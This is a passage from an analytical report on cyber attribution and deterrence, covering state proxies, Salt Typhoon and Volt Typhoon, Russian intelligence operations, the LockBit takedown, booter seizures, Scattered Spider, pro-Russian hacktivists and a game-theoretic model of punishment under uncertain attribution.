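The design doesn't rule out other explanations, though. A cyberattack differs from an armed attack in more ways than deniability, and cadets may simply have found it less alarming. An insurgent group is also a weaker target than Iran, and Sukin and Hedgecock count a strike on insurgents as less intense than a strike on Iran. The finding about escalation may partly reflect how they measured it, because cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army were already near the top of the list of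 responses and had little room to go higher. Cadets are also more hawkish than civilians and don't decide foreign policy. And the scenario involved casualties, so the results are weak evidence of how a government would respond to the silent copying of files.

A state that hides its part can spread suspicion over several states, even if it fails to persuade anyone that no state was involved. Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 58% guessed that a state was behind them anyway. 44 of them named Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia. The scenario gave no right answer, but in a real case at least some of these guesses would have been wrong.

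### What a proxy buys

Proxies are outside groups, such as criminal gangs, private companies or patriotic hackers, who attack on a state's behalf. Canfil asks why states use them, since people usually delegate a job to somebody who is better at it, and states often have more skilled hackers than private groups do. If so, proxies must offer some other benefit, and the obvious candidate is deniability.

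Canfil argues that this benefit shrinks the more a state helps its proxy. Money, tools and instructions make the proxy more effective, but they also make it easier to hold the state responsible. Under draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission produced in 2001, a state is responsible for what private people do if it directs or controls their conduct, or later adopts it as its own. A proxy needs a lot of help to get into a well-defended target, so the state may do better to carry out the attack itself. It would probably get the blame anyway, and it would avoid relying on people it can't fully control.

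In Canfil's model, using proxies therefore makes sense only under fairly narrow conditions. They are most useful to a state whose private hackers are skilled and sympathetic to its goals, because it only has to avoid prosecuting or extraditing them. If skilled hackers oppose the government, it has to bribe or threaten them, which ties it to the attack. Sympathetic amateurs need training and equipment, and Canfil considers them even riskier for the sponsor. A state with no capable hackers of its own may still hire mercenaries because it has no better option.

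One weakness of this reasoning is that sponsors worry about more than legal responsibility. Canfil himself notes that governments blame suspected sponsors without meeting the legal standard of proof. The law may also be less of a threat than he suggests. Chatham House (2026) points out that few rules of international law address non-state actors and that the means of enforcement are limited. It says the resulting "normative safe zone" is one reason cyber proxies appeal to Russia. Public opinion gives sponsors some protection too. In survey experiments that Sukin and Hedgecock cite, Williamson found that people wanted retaliation against proxies just as much as against the states sponsoring them, but blamed a state less when it had used a proxy.

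States may also hire outsiders to get more work done. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) describes how China's Ministry of State Security draws on private or semi-private companies for Salt Typhoon's operations. One of them, Sichuan Juxinhe, has hardly any legitimate business and is probably a front. Another, Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, is a real contractor whose router-control products could also serve attackers. Such companies register web domains, lease servers and supply software in bulk. If they do these jobs better or more cheaply than the ministry could, it has a reason to hire them besides deniability.

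These arrangements didn't hide Salt Typhoon very well. DomainTools linked at least 45 domains to the group. Contractors had registered many of them under invented American identities, such as "Monica Burch" of Los Angeles, and 47% of the records used the same encrypted email provider. DomainTools calls this a serious lapse but suggests it may have been deliberate, because American-looking registrations blend in with ordinary US traffic. Either way, whoever set up the domains seems to have cared more about speed and volume than deniability. But DomainTools' business is analysing domain records, so it is most likely to find groups that are careless with domains.

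### Groups that carried on

Salt Typhoon seems to have ignored public attribution, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Stimson reports in *Chinese Hackers Still Breaching U.S. Telecoms Despite Sanctions* that Recorded Future saw the group break into five telecoms companies between December 2024 and January 2025. The victims were an American internet provider, the US affiliate of a British company, and providers in Italy, South Africa and Thailand. The group also tried to break into more than 1,000 Cisco devices worldwide.

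The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe on 17 January 2025. If the period Recorded Future studied ran from 1 December to 31 January, 47 of its 62 days came before the sanctions, and all five break-ins may have too. The claim that the group carried on "despite sanctions" therefore rested on Recorded Future's expectation that it would. But the five break-ins do show that the group kept going after publicity, because American newspapers had exposed the telecoms campaign in autumn 2024.

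Later statements from the FBI are better evidence about the period after the sanctions. In July 2025 Brett Leatherman, the head of its cyber division, described the group as largely contained in the US telecoms networks. CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 his colleague Michael Machtinger said the threat was still very much ongoing. The two statements are compatible, because Leatherman was describing networks whose owners had spent months looking for the intruders, while Machtinger was describing a group whose break-ins he estimated had affected more than 80 countries. Machtinger also said that the companies that worked with the government early on had limited the damage best. The FBI has an interest in promoting such cooperation, but removing the intruders seems to have hindered the group more than naming it did.

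Salt Typhoon also had few expensive tools to lose. Machtinger said the group had mostly got in through basic weaknesses, not zero-day exploits, and owners had failed to patch the Cisco devices in Recorded Future's report. We can therefore learn more about attribution from this case than from Careto's shutdown, where the loss of tools and the risk of being named are hard to separate.

Even so, a state that carries on after exposure may have cared a great deal about exposure beforehand. Once other governments have named it, much of the damage is done, and naming it again embarrasses it less. Suppose the attacker in the invented example loses 0.1V from a second attribution instead of V, and everything else stays the same. L falls from 0.9V to 0.45V, and the chance of success it needs falls from 47% to 31%. The state now has more reason to attack than it did before it was caught, even though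 its attitude to risk hasn't changed.

China may have handled another group differently. US agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of breaking into American power, water and transport systems so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. China has publicly denied this. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had privately linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. The American officials present took the remarks as an admission and a warning. The remarks were indirect and the account comes from the American side, so the Americans may have read too much into them.

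If they understood correctly, China publicly denied the operation but acknowledged it to the victim. That fits the operation's goal, because the ability to shut down a power grid can discourage the United States from defending Taiwan only if American leaders know that China has it. But defenders who find the intruders in a particular power company can remove them, ending China's access there. China would therefore have good reason to fear detection in each network but little reason to fear that Washington knew who was responsible.

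North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts require secrecy for a much shorter time. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve payments, so the theft looked like a routine transfer. The theft was obvious once the money was gone, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea five days later. The FBI had already blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $620 million in 2022 from Ronin, a network used for an online game, but that evidently didn't stop the thefts.

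North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, so one more accusation could do it little harm, and it did not need anyone to believe it was innocent. But the thieves could still lose the money, because exchanges can freeze coins they trace to a theft, whoever stole them. To keep it, North Korea had to avoid detection until the transfer went through and then move the coins faster than investigators could trace them.

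### Two Russian services

Two Russian intelligence services used nearly the same method to break in and then behaved very differently. In 2020 the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in updates of network-management software made by SolarWinds, an American company. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and the SVR followed up on only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. It may have lacked the staff to exploit more, but each additional victim would also have raised the risk of discovery. The operation ran for most of the year before FireEye found it.

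In June 2017 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, spread a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and US officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

Both the SVR and the GRU cared about being caught. The GRU took some trouble to hide its role, using a false ransom demand to make an act of state sabotage look like crime. But it could not hide the destruction, so its operation was covert, whereas the SVR's was clandestine. Both agencies carried on after governments named them. Western governments blamed the GRU for NotPetya in February 2018, and in April 2022 GRU hackers tried to cut off electricity in part of Ukraine. The United States blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds operation in April 2021,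 and in late 2023 SVR hackers broke into the email accounts of senior staff at Microsoft.

These cases don't settle whether the difference lies in the agency or the mission, because the SVR was spying and the GRU was destroying data. The Democratic Party case is a fairer comparison, because both services attacked the same organisation. The security company CrowdStrike found two Russian groups in the party's network, and Western governments later tied one to the SVR and the other to the GRU. The SVR's group had been there unnoticed since the summer of 2015. The GRU's group arrived in the spring of 2016, and the documents it stole soon appeared in public. But here too the services probably had different purposes, and a service that plans to publish what it steals can't keep the theft secret for long.

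Sensitivity to attribution therefore doesn't seem to be uniform across a state, since groups working for the same government take very different precautions. The mission probably explains more, because it determines how long the operation has to stay secret and whether the sponsor gains or loses when the victim guesses who is behind it. The agency may also matter, since agencies have different habits and only some have to answer for diplomatic damage. But governments tend to give spying and sabotage to different agencies, so the agency's influence is hard to separate from the mission's. The state still matters because some states have more that other countries can take away. North Korea has so little left to lose that attribution probably does little harm to it in most of its missions.

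### The operations nobody knows about

All the cases in this section were discovered by somebody, which makes states look more careless than they are. Suppose two intelligence services each run 100 operations, and outsiders discover 5 of the careful service's operations and 50 of the careless one's. The careless service then accounts for 91% of the 55 operations on the public record, although it ran only half of the total. Somebody who studied only that record would conclude that states rarely bother to hide.

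The few operations by the careful service that come to light are also unusual. In some, an operator made a mistake, and in others, the mission involved damage that nobody could overlook. SolarWinds, a famous example of Russian stealth, was discovered, and the SVR may have run more cautious operations that nobody has found.

Governments filter the record again when they decide which culprits to name. They may keep quiet when publishing the evidence would reveal a valuable source, and careless attackers leave evidence that is easier to publish. Governments may also be reluctant to accuse an ally or expose their own operations. Most of the accusations in this section come from the United States, which probably helps explain why China, Russia and North Korea dominate it.

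Cormac and Aldrich accept that some covert operations have never surfaced because the sponsor stayed hidden, but they argue that many operations with a reputation for success were not secret. Those cases show that an operation can succeed without a believable denial, but not how often states rely on one, because nobody can count the operations in which the denial worked or nobody asked for one.

Comparing a group's behaviour before and after exposure avoids part of the difficulty. Salt Typhoon's later break-ins are evidence of how that group responded to publicity, whatever other groups do in secret. But such comparisons still leave out groups that have never been exposed.

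Leaks from inside an attacking organisation are more useful, because they can reveal operations that the victims never noticed. In 2024 somebody published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor that DomainTools connects to Salt Typhoon. The documents described the company's tools and its work for state clients. But i-Soon is one contractor in a large industry, and since it failed to protect its own files, it may be less careful than the others.

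## Criminals and hacktivists: which kinds of exposure they accept

Spies try to keep their operations secret, but extortionists and hacktivists announce theirs, and some claim attacks that other people carried out. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack to get paid, while a hacktivist has to tell the public because an unexplained website outage looks like a technical fault.

Neither criminals nor hacktivists have to reveal who they are. The gang LockBit leased out ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays for the key, and listed its victims on a public website. Its administrator, who called himself LockBitSupp, wanted victims to know about each attack and recognise the gang's name, but he wanted to keep his own identity secret. He offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal it, according to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* by the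 National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads Britain's fight against organised crime.

"Exposure" can therefore mean exposure of the attack, the group's name or the individual attacker. Even exposure of the attack suits extortionists only after they have copied or encrypted the victim's data, because until then they have nothing to bargain with.

Many criminals never need to tell their victims about an attack. Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider hacker pleads guilty to stealing $8 million in cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that Tyler Buchanan, a Scottish member of the hacking network Scattered Spider, pleaded guilty in a case about the theft of more than $8 million in cryptocurrency. Like North Korea's thieves, he and his partners had no reason to alert their victims. Yet the same network became famous for extorting two casino operators, Caesars and MGM.

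### The chance of punishment and its size

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how punishment discourages crime in a paper of 1968. In his model, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of suffering it. Write Y for the gain, f for the punishment in the same units, and p for the chance of punishment. If the offender keeps the gain either way, the average result is

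Y − p × f,

and an offender who is indifferent to risk commits the crime when this is above zero. This is the earlier rule for a data thief who keeps the copy, except that p is the chance of punishment, which can be much lower than the chance of detection.

Suppose a hacker can make $100,000 from a crime and regards a prison sentence as equivalent to losing $1 million. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected cost is $50,000, which is less than the gain. Doubling either the chance of punishment or the severity of the sentence would raise the expected cost to $100,000, so certainty and severity matter equally to this hacker. In Becker's model, severity matters more to risk-averse offenders, and certainty matters more only to offenders who like risk.

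The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on actual offenders in 2013 and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence, and that making long sentences even longer adds little. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like risk. Another possible explanation is that they care little about the distant future. If the first year in prison counts as 1 and each later year counts 0.8 times as much to them as the year before, five years add up to 3.4 and ten years to 4.5. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten then makes the punishment only a third worse, whereas doubling the chance of punishment doubles the expected punishment. Most of this research is about offline crime, so it may not fully apply to hacking.

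A safe haven lowers the chance of punishment, which is the product of the chances of identification, arrest and conviction. If police identify half of all offenders, arrest 40% of those identified and convict 90% of those arrested, the chance of punishment is 18%. For offenders in a safe haven, the arrest rate might drop to 0.2%, which would reduce the chance of punishment to 0.09%. The punishment would then have to be equivalent to a loss of about $111 million to outweigh a gain of $100,000. Better attribution would hardly help, since identifying every offender instead of half of them would only raise the chance of punishment to 0.18%.

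This protection ends when a hacker leaves the country. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how a suspected LockBit developer was arrested on holiday at the request of French authorities. If each trip abroad carried a 5% risk of arrest, ten trips would carry a 40% risk. A wanted hacker can avoid this risk by never leaving, but he then loses the freedom to travel. Naming a suspect publicly warns him to stay at home, so governments have to choose between naming him and keeping the charges secret until he can be arrested. In Buchanan's case, US authorities unsealed the charges in November 2024, months after Spanish police had arrested him, according to The Hacker News' *Scattered Spider Hacker Gets 10 Years, $13M Restitution* (2025).

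### The takeover of LockBit

Fear is only one possible reason that attacks fall after a police operation. Deterrence means attackers stop because they fear the consequences. Disruption means they want to continue but have lost their servers, tools or partners. Displacement means they continue under another name or with another supplier, so one group's decline looks like a decline in crime.

*Inside LockBit* (2025) explains that LockBit's core developers leased their ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the profits. The affiliates carried out most of the break-ins. The police operation, called Cronos, interrupted the gang's services on 19 February 2024, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*. The NCA, which had already infiltrated the gang's network, took it over, including the website where LockBit published its victims' data. Police then used that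 website to publish information about LockBit.

Much of what they published was about how affiliates were likely to fare. The NCA had identified 194 affiliates, and up to 114 of them had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom. The NCA also announced that it would pursue affiliates, including those who had made no money. In Becker's terms, it was trying to reduce the gain that affiliates expected and increase how likely they thought punishment was.

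It also tried to damage LockBit's reputation. A victim who pays a ransom relies on the gang's promise to restore the files and delete the stolen copies. The NCA revealed that LockBit did not routinely delete the data and that its decryption tools had sometimes failed. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built another 127 attacks.

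In May 2024 the NCA identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia froze his assets and banned him from entering, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He had once offered the same sum to anyone who could reveal his identity.

By then monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, and the NCA counted only 69 active affiliates. But the NCA was judging its own operation after less than three months. The 194 also seem to include people who had already given up or never started, since only 148 had built an attack. Meanwhile, LockBit made itself look busier than it was by listing victims from before the takeover on its new website and claiming attacks made with other gangs' ransomware.

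*Inside LockBit* cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that the gang's revenue fell by almost 80%. But LockBit relaunched and remained active throughout 2024. A leaked database contains its affiliates' records and negotiations with victims up to 29 April 2025, so the gang still had affiliates more than a year after the takeover.

The affiliates who left may have quit or joined a rival, and we can't tell which from LockBit's own figures. Total ransomware payments provide a little evidence. *Dumb and Dumber* (Uren, 2025), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, quotes the US Treasury's finding that these payments fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024. If all the affiliates had moved to rivals without losing income, the total should have fallen less. But victims were also becoming less willing to pay, so police action doesn't explain the whole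 fall.

Europol's *Organised crime online* reports that ransomware groups now splinter more and don't last as long, which makes it harder to identify the people behind them. Destroying a criminal brand may make victims less willing to pay, but it can also make everyone who worked under it less likely to be punished.

### Attacks for hire

The best measurements of the effects of police action concern a much pettier crime, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. These attacks flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until real users can't get through. Websites known as booters sell them from a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Researchers can count DDoS attacks, which they cannot do for most crimes.

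In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One of the booters soon reopened at a new web address.

A larger campaign followed four years later. On 14 December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and on 5 May 2023 they seized those of 11, nine of them for the second time. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effects with four independent sources. They visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded how many attacks each claimed to have carried out. The other sources were two networks of decoy servers, which imitated the misconfigured machines that booters use to bounce traffic at their victims, and customer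 alerts shared by NETSCOUT, a security company. They used a statistical model to compare the weekly counts with those expected from the trend and the season. All four sources showed a fall after the December seizures.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers (Hopscotch) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| Decoy servers (AmpPot) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
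| NETSCOUT alerts, for the type of attack booters mostly sell | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

Vu and colleagues sum this up as a fall of 20 to 40% that lasted about six weeks at most. The size of the fall is uncertain. For the Hopscotch data, their model's estimate works out at 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 62%. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have had less effect than the table suggests. The May seizures had no clear effect on any of the four counts.

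Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and usually at a very similar address. All 11 seized in May returned. But the new addresses drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even as the number of attacks recovered. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, had survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones opened. The seizures disrupted particular sellers, but most of the demand apparently moved elsewhere.

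They probably deterred some sellers too. Twenty-three booters never returned after December, and one operator wrote the next day that the business had become risky and more police action was coming. On a popular hacking forum, people had earlier dismissed British police as incompetent. After the campaign, some wrote that they feared arrest, though Vu and colleagues found only a few such posts.

An earlier experiment isolates the effect of deterrence better, because it left every booter running. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. While the adverts ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

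Adverts alone could work, perhaps because many customers believed that using a booter was legal and few took precautions. Only about 2% of the visits that researchers recorded to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. People who take so few precautions probably think they have nothing to fear, and a warning can change their minds. A LockBit affiliate who already hides his address would learn little from such a warning.

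### Scattered Spider within reach of the police

Most members of Scattered Spider are young native English speakers, and many live in Britain or the United States. They have no safe haven, so Becker's model would predict more caution from them than from a gang in Russia. A typical attack starts with a caller who pretends to be an employee and talks a company's help desk into resetting a password.

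Courts have punished several of them severely. Noah Urban, a 20-year-old from Florida, received ten years in August 2025 and had to pay victims $13 million. Buchanan received six years, and the other three defendants in their case also went to prison, according to the Swedish news site Realtid's *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort*. In July 2026 a British court sentenced Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's computers in 2024. The attack cost the agency an estimated £29 million, according to Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026).

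The attacks continued after the arrests of Urban and Buchanan. Attackers connected with the network later hit the British companies Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, according to ITPro's *Brit pleads guilty amid Scattered Spider hacking spree claims*. In April 2026, Help Net Security reported that new members were replacing those arrested. Part of the network has joined with two other groups, ShinyHunters and LAPSUS$, and now operates as Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters.

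The 2025 attacks don't prove that prison deters nobody in these circles. Scattered Spider is the security industry's name for a loose network, which the security company Group-IB describes as several smaller groups that share tools and methods but often work independently. The 2025 attackers therefore weren't necessarily close to the people police had arrested in 2024. They also couldn't have known how the trials would end, since the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op came in April 2025, four months before Urban's sentence. Those in prison have at least stopped attacking, whether or not their imprisonment deterred their friends.

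Punishment was also slow. Police searched Buchanan's home in April 2023 and found details of numerous victims on one of his devices. They arrested him more than a year later, and he pleaded guilty only in April 2026. During that first year, it would have looked to an acquaintance as if the police had let him go. Research on the certainty of punishment suggests that this impression matters more for deterrence than the 22-year maximum sentence he eventually faced.

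The merger into Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters may be a response to arrests. Adam Darrah of the security company ZeroFox told The Hacker News that groups often team up under such pressure, and that the combined operation can be more dangerous. Ransomware gangs splintered under similar pressure, so police can't easily predict how groups will respond.

### NoName057(16) after the raids

NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that appeared in March 2022, recruits volunteers for DDoS attacks on countries that support Ukraine. The volunteers install a program called DDoSia, which uses their own phones and computers in the attacks. The group claims responsibility on the messaging service Telegram and pays the most active volunteers in cryptocurrency. The Insider's *Pro-Russian hackers create app for DDoS attacks on government websites in Europe* gives a rate of 50 "decoins", worth about 2.4 cents each,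 for 500,000 successful hits in a day. That is little more than a dollar, so most of the reward must be patriotism, or the fun of a group that calls itself an online game.

From 14 to 17 July 2025, police in Europe and the United States acted against the group in Operation Eastwood. They disrupted more than 100 servers, searched 24 homes, arrested two people and obtained seven arrest warrants, according to Help Net Security's *Global crackdown hits pro-Russian cybercrime, 100+ systems taken down worldwide*. They also messaged over 1,000 supporters to warn that they could face prosecution. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, announced the result in a press release, *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025).

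The attacks resumed within days. Vot Tak, a news outlet based in Poland, and the research group RKS.Global analysed the commands that the organisers sent to volunteers' devices between 2023 and 2026. The organisers sent about 6,300 commands a month before the operation and 7,708 a month afterwards, an increase of 22%. About 300 attacks a month made a website unavailable.

The Insider's article takes this as a sign that the operation failed, but the figures don't quite establish that. An average that goes back to 2023 hides any growth that was already under way, and organisers who have lost volunteers might send more commands to make up for it. The published figures also don't show how many of the 1,000 recipients uninstalled DDoSia, which would be a useful test of the warnings. Still, the organisers had evidently kept or rebuilt the means to attack. *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian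 Cybercrime*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls the operation highly disruptive, "at least temporarily".

The group named Denmark as its next target in a private channel, then attacked Danish government and political party websites during local elections in November 2025. Officials bought camping lanterns and printed paper voter lists in case of outages, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026). The group got the attention it wanted, although most of the sites soon came back and the vote was not disrupted.

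Arrests seem to have done more harm to hacktivists whose leaders lived where police could arrest them. In 2011 prominent members of Anonymous, a loose activist collective, formed a splinter group called LulzSec, which leaked data from Sony Pictures and the security firm Stratfor. Police arrested many of its members, and Anonymous fragmented. *Out of the Shadows* (2021) reports that earlier studies found the collective largely inactive afterwards, but the paper itself examines how Anonymous reappeared on Twitter during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Other people can still use such a movement's name after police imprison its leaders.

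The suspected leaders of NoName057(16) live in Moscow, so an arrest warrant does little more than keep them from travelling abroad. The volunteers in France or Spain, who earn about a dollar a day, face most of the risk of prison.

### Activist names and state sponsors

The people who run NoName057(16) may not be activists, though its volunteers can still be sincere. One of the group's suspected leaders heads a Russian organisation set up on President Putin's orders in 2018, officially to monitor the internet for the safety of young people. The organisation's employees helped write DDoSia and build the network behind it, according to US charges announced in December 2025 (*Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*). Denmark's military intelligence service also says that the Russian state uses the group as a tool.

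A front persona is an invented criminal or activist identity that a state operates behind. Guccifer 2.0, the supposed Romanian who released the US Democratic Party's documents, was probably one. The state wants the persona to attract as much attention as possible, because a threat frightens only people who hear about it. The state can benefit from the effect and still deny involvement.

The Justice Department alleges that Russia's GRU founded, funded and directed the group CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, or CARR. It says CARR posted photos and videos of its attacks on Telegram, where it had more than 75,000 followers. According to the department, CARR members tampered with American water systems, spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, and attacked a meat-processing plant in Los Angeles, where thousands of pounds of meat spoiled and ammonia leaked.

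Uren considers the attacks less serious. He points out that the spilled water would not fill an Olympic swimming pool, and that prosecutors describe the damage at the meat plant as "more than $5,000". CARR's members also moved the equipment around at a car wash in Florida. US agencies say such groups exaggerate their effects. The GRU stopped paying for the DDoS attacks on the ground that they caused no damage. The administrators, unhappy with the funding, started a new group called Z-Pentest. A sponsor that hides behind a persona may therefore end up with partners who care more about attention than about its aims.

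Most of the legal risk fell on people other than the sponsor. Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian, faces up to 27 years in prison if convicted in the CARR case. When the department announced the charges, she had already been extradited to the United States and had pleaded not guilty. The announcement gives only a nickname for the person who allegedly told CARR what to attack. Prosecutors link that nickname to at least one GRU officer. CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them minors.

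The name CyberAv3ngers gave Iran less cover. In November 2023 hackers broke into Israeli-made industrial controllers, small computers that run pumps and valves, at water utilities in several US states. The screens read "You have been hacked, down with Israel". *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attacks to people affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards who were using the CyberAv3ngers persona. On 2 February 2024, less than three months after the attacks, the United States was sure enough of the sponsor to sanction six officials of the Guards' cyber command, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*.

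The attacks continued after the sanctions, but the group changed its methods. In April 2026 US agencies warned of a new Iranian-affiliated campaign against industrial controllers. Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Warn Of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices* describes it as broader than the one in 2023. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks later found that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months renting and rotating more than 65 servers. The servers ran ordinary engineering software, so the group's connections could pass for legitimate maintenance. The intruders now altered the instructions that control equipment and falsified the readings that operators see, instead of putting slogans on screens.

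A group that began by seeking publicity therefore became quieter. Exposure may have taught its members caution, but their change in purpose is enough to explain this. An attacker who displays a slogan needs the victim to see it, while one who interferes with a water plant needs the operators to notice as late as possible.

### The people behind the names

An attacker "accepts exposure" if they let the victim or the public learn of an attack, at a time they choose and under a name they invented. The same attacker may not accept being identified, and it is hardest to tell whether young offenders, gangs in safe havens and state fronts would.

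Jubair and Flowers gave contradictory signs about whether they feared punishment. Flowers had kept a video of Jubair inside Transport for London's systems, which is reckless for anyone who fears prosecution. But Jubair refused to give investigators the PINs and passwords for his devices, even though the refusal brought a further charge, so he evidently did not accept punishment. Police first arrested Flowers three days after the intrusion ended, when he was 16 or 17, and later arrested him again for breaking the bail conditions on his use of devices. Flowers may have underestimated his chances of going to prison, thought little about the future, or enjoyed the risk. Each explanation calls for a different response. Warnings can correct a mistaken belief, and quick arrests can influence someone who thinks little about the future, but if the attacker enjoys the risk, the victim's best hope is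 probably to make the attack fail.

Khoroshev seems to have feared being identified even though he was a Russian whom Western police could not easily reach. Now that his name is public, he can't safely travel to many countries. He may also have worried that criminals or officials at home would want a share of his money. The sanctions could hurt his business too. An asset freeze generally forbids people from sending money to the person it covers, so a victim who pays LockBit now risks breaking the law. Attribution can therefore harm a gang like his even when a safe haven protects its leader from prison.

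A front group run by a state loses the least when its name is exposed. LockBit needed years to build a reputation that made victims pay, and the NCA could damage it by proving that the gang broke its promises. A front makes no such promises, and the state can use its name freely because it is easy to replace. If an unknown activist group announced that it had published an AI company's model weights, the company would know about the theft at once, but it couldn't tell from the announcement whether the thieves were teenagers whom police could arrest or officers of a foreign service who would use a different name next time.

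## Threatening punishment when the culprit is uncertain

In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel took sensitive data from US military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show what can go wrong when a government wants to punish an attack but isn't sure who did it. Doubt weakens a threat because it lowers the chance of punishment. Baliga and colleagues argue that it also connects the attackers to each other, because how suspicious one of them looks depends on what the others do.

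### Two suspects and one attack

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, which it can take or pass up. The defender then receives a signal, meaning everything it knows about the event, such as the servers involved, the style of the code and the choice of target. Signals can mislead the defender in three ways. It can misidentify the attacker, as when teenagers were mistaken for Iraq. It can fail to detect an attack, as Iran did when it blamed the centrifuges broken by Stuxnet on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. It can also raise a false alarm, as the US Democratic Party did in 2018 when it mistook testers working for its own Michigan branch for Russian hackers.

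After seeing the signal, the defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains y by punishing a guilty party and y − 1 by punishing an innocent one, so a mistake costs it 1. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, punishing that suspect brings y − (1 − β) on average, and the defender does it when

β > 1 − y.

A defender may punish a country by mistake even when it does nothing, so a potential attacker weighs its gain against the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings. If a country faces punishment 60% of the time when it attacks and 40% of the time when it doesn't, attacking adds only 20 percentage points to its risk, and it will attack for any gain greater than a fifth of the harm the punishment would do. A government that blames the same country for every attack therefore does little to deter that country.

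Suppose two attackers, A and B, have equally many opportunities to attack. A attacks at a rate of 0.3 and B at a rate of 0.1. If an attack happens and the signal doesn't help identify the attacker, the probability that B is guilty is 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25. A defender with y = 0.8 punishes anyone whose probability of guilt is above 0.20, so it punishes B. If A's rate rises to 0.9, B's probability of guilt falls to 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.10, and the defender no longer punishes B, even though B's attack rate hasn't changed.

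B can now raise its attack rate to 0.225 before the probability that it is guilty returns to 0.20. At that rate, the probability that A is guilty has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, so B's extra attacks also protect A a little from blame.

A threshold of 0.20 is very low. At the original rates, the defender would punish both suspects for one attack, and B would be three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Most governments would want to be at least 50% sure, and a defender with that threshold would never punish B if the signal gave no information about identity. But the effect also occurs with a more informative signal. Suppose an attack by B looks like B's work 80% of the time, and an attack by A looks like B's work 20% of the time. At the original rates, the probability that B carried out an attack that looks like B's work is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.06), or 57%. When A's rate rises to 0.9, this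 falls to 31%, and a defender who requires 50% stops punishing B.

The attackers can't keep encouraging each other indefinitely, because suspicion depends on how often each one attacks relative to the others. If A and B both double their attacks, each looks as guilty as before. But it is a mistake for a defender to watch only the biggest attackers, since a minor one can attack while suspicion falls on the bigger ones.

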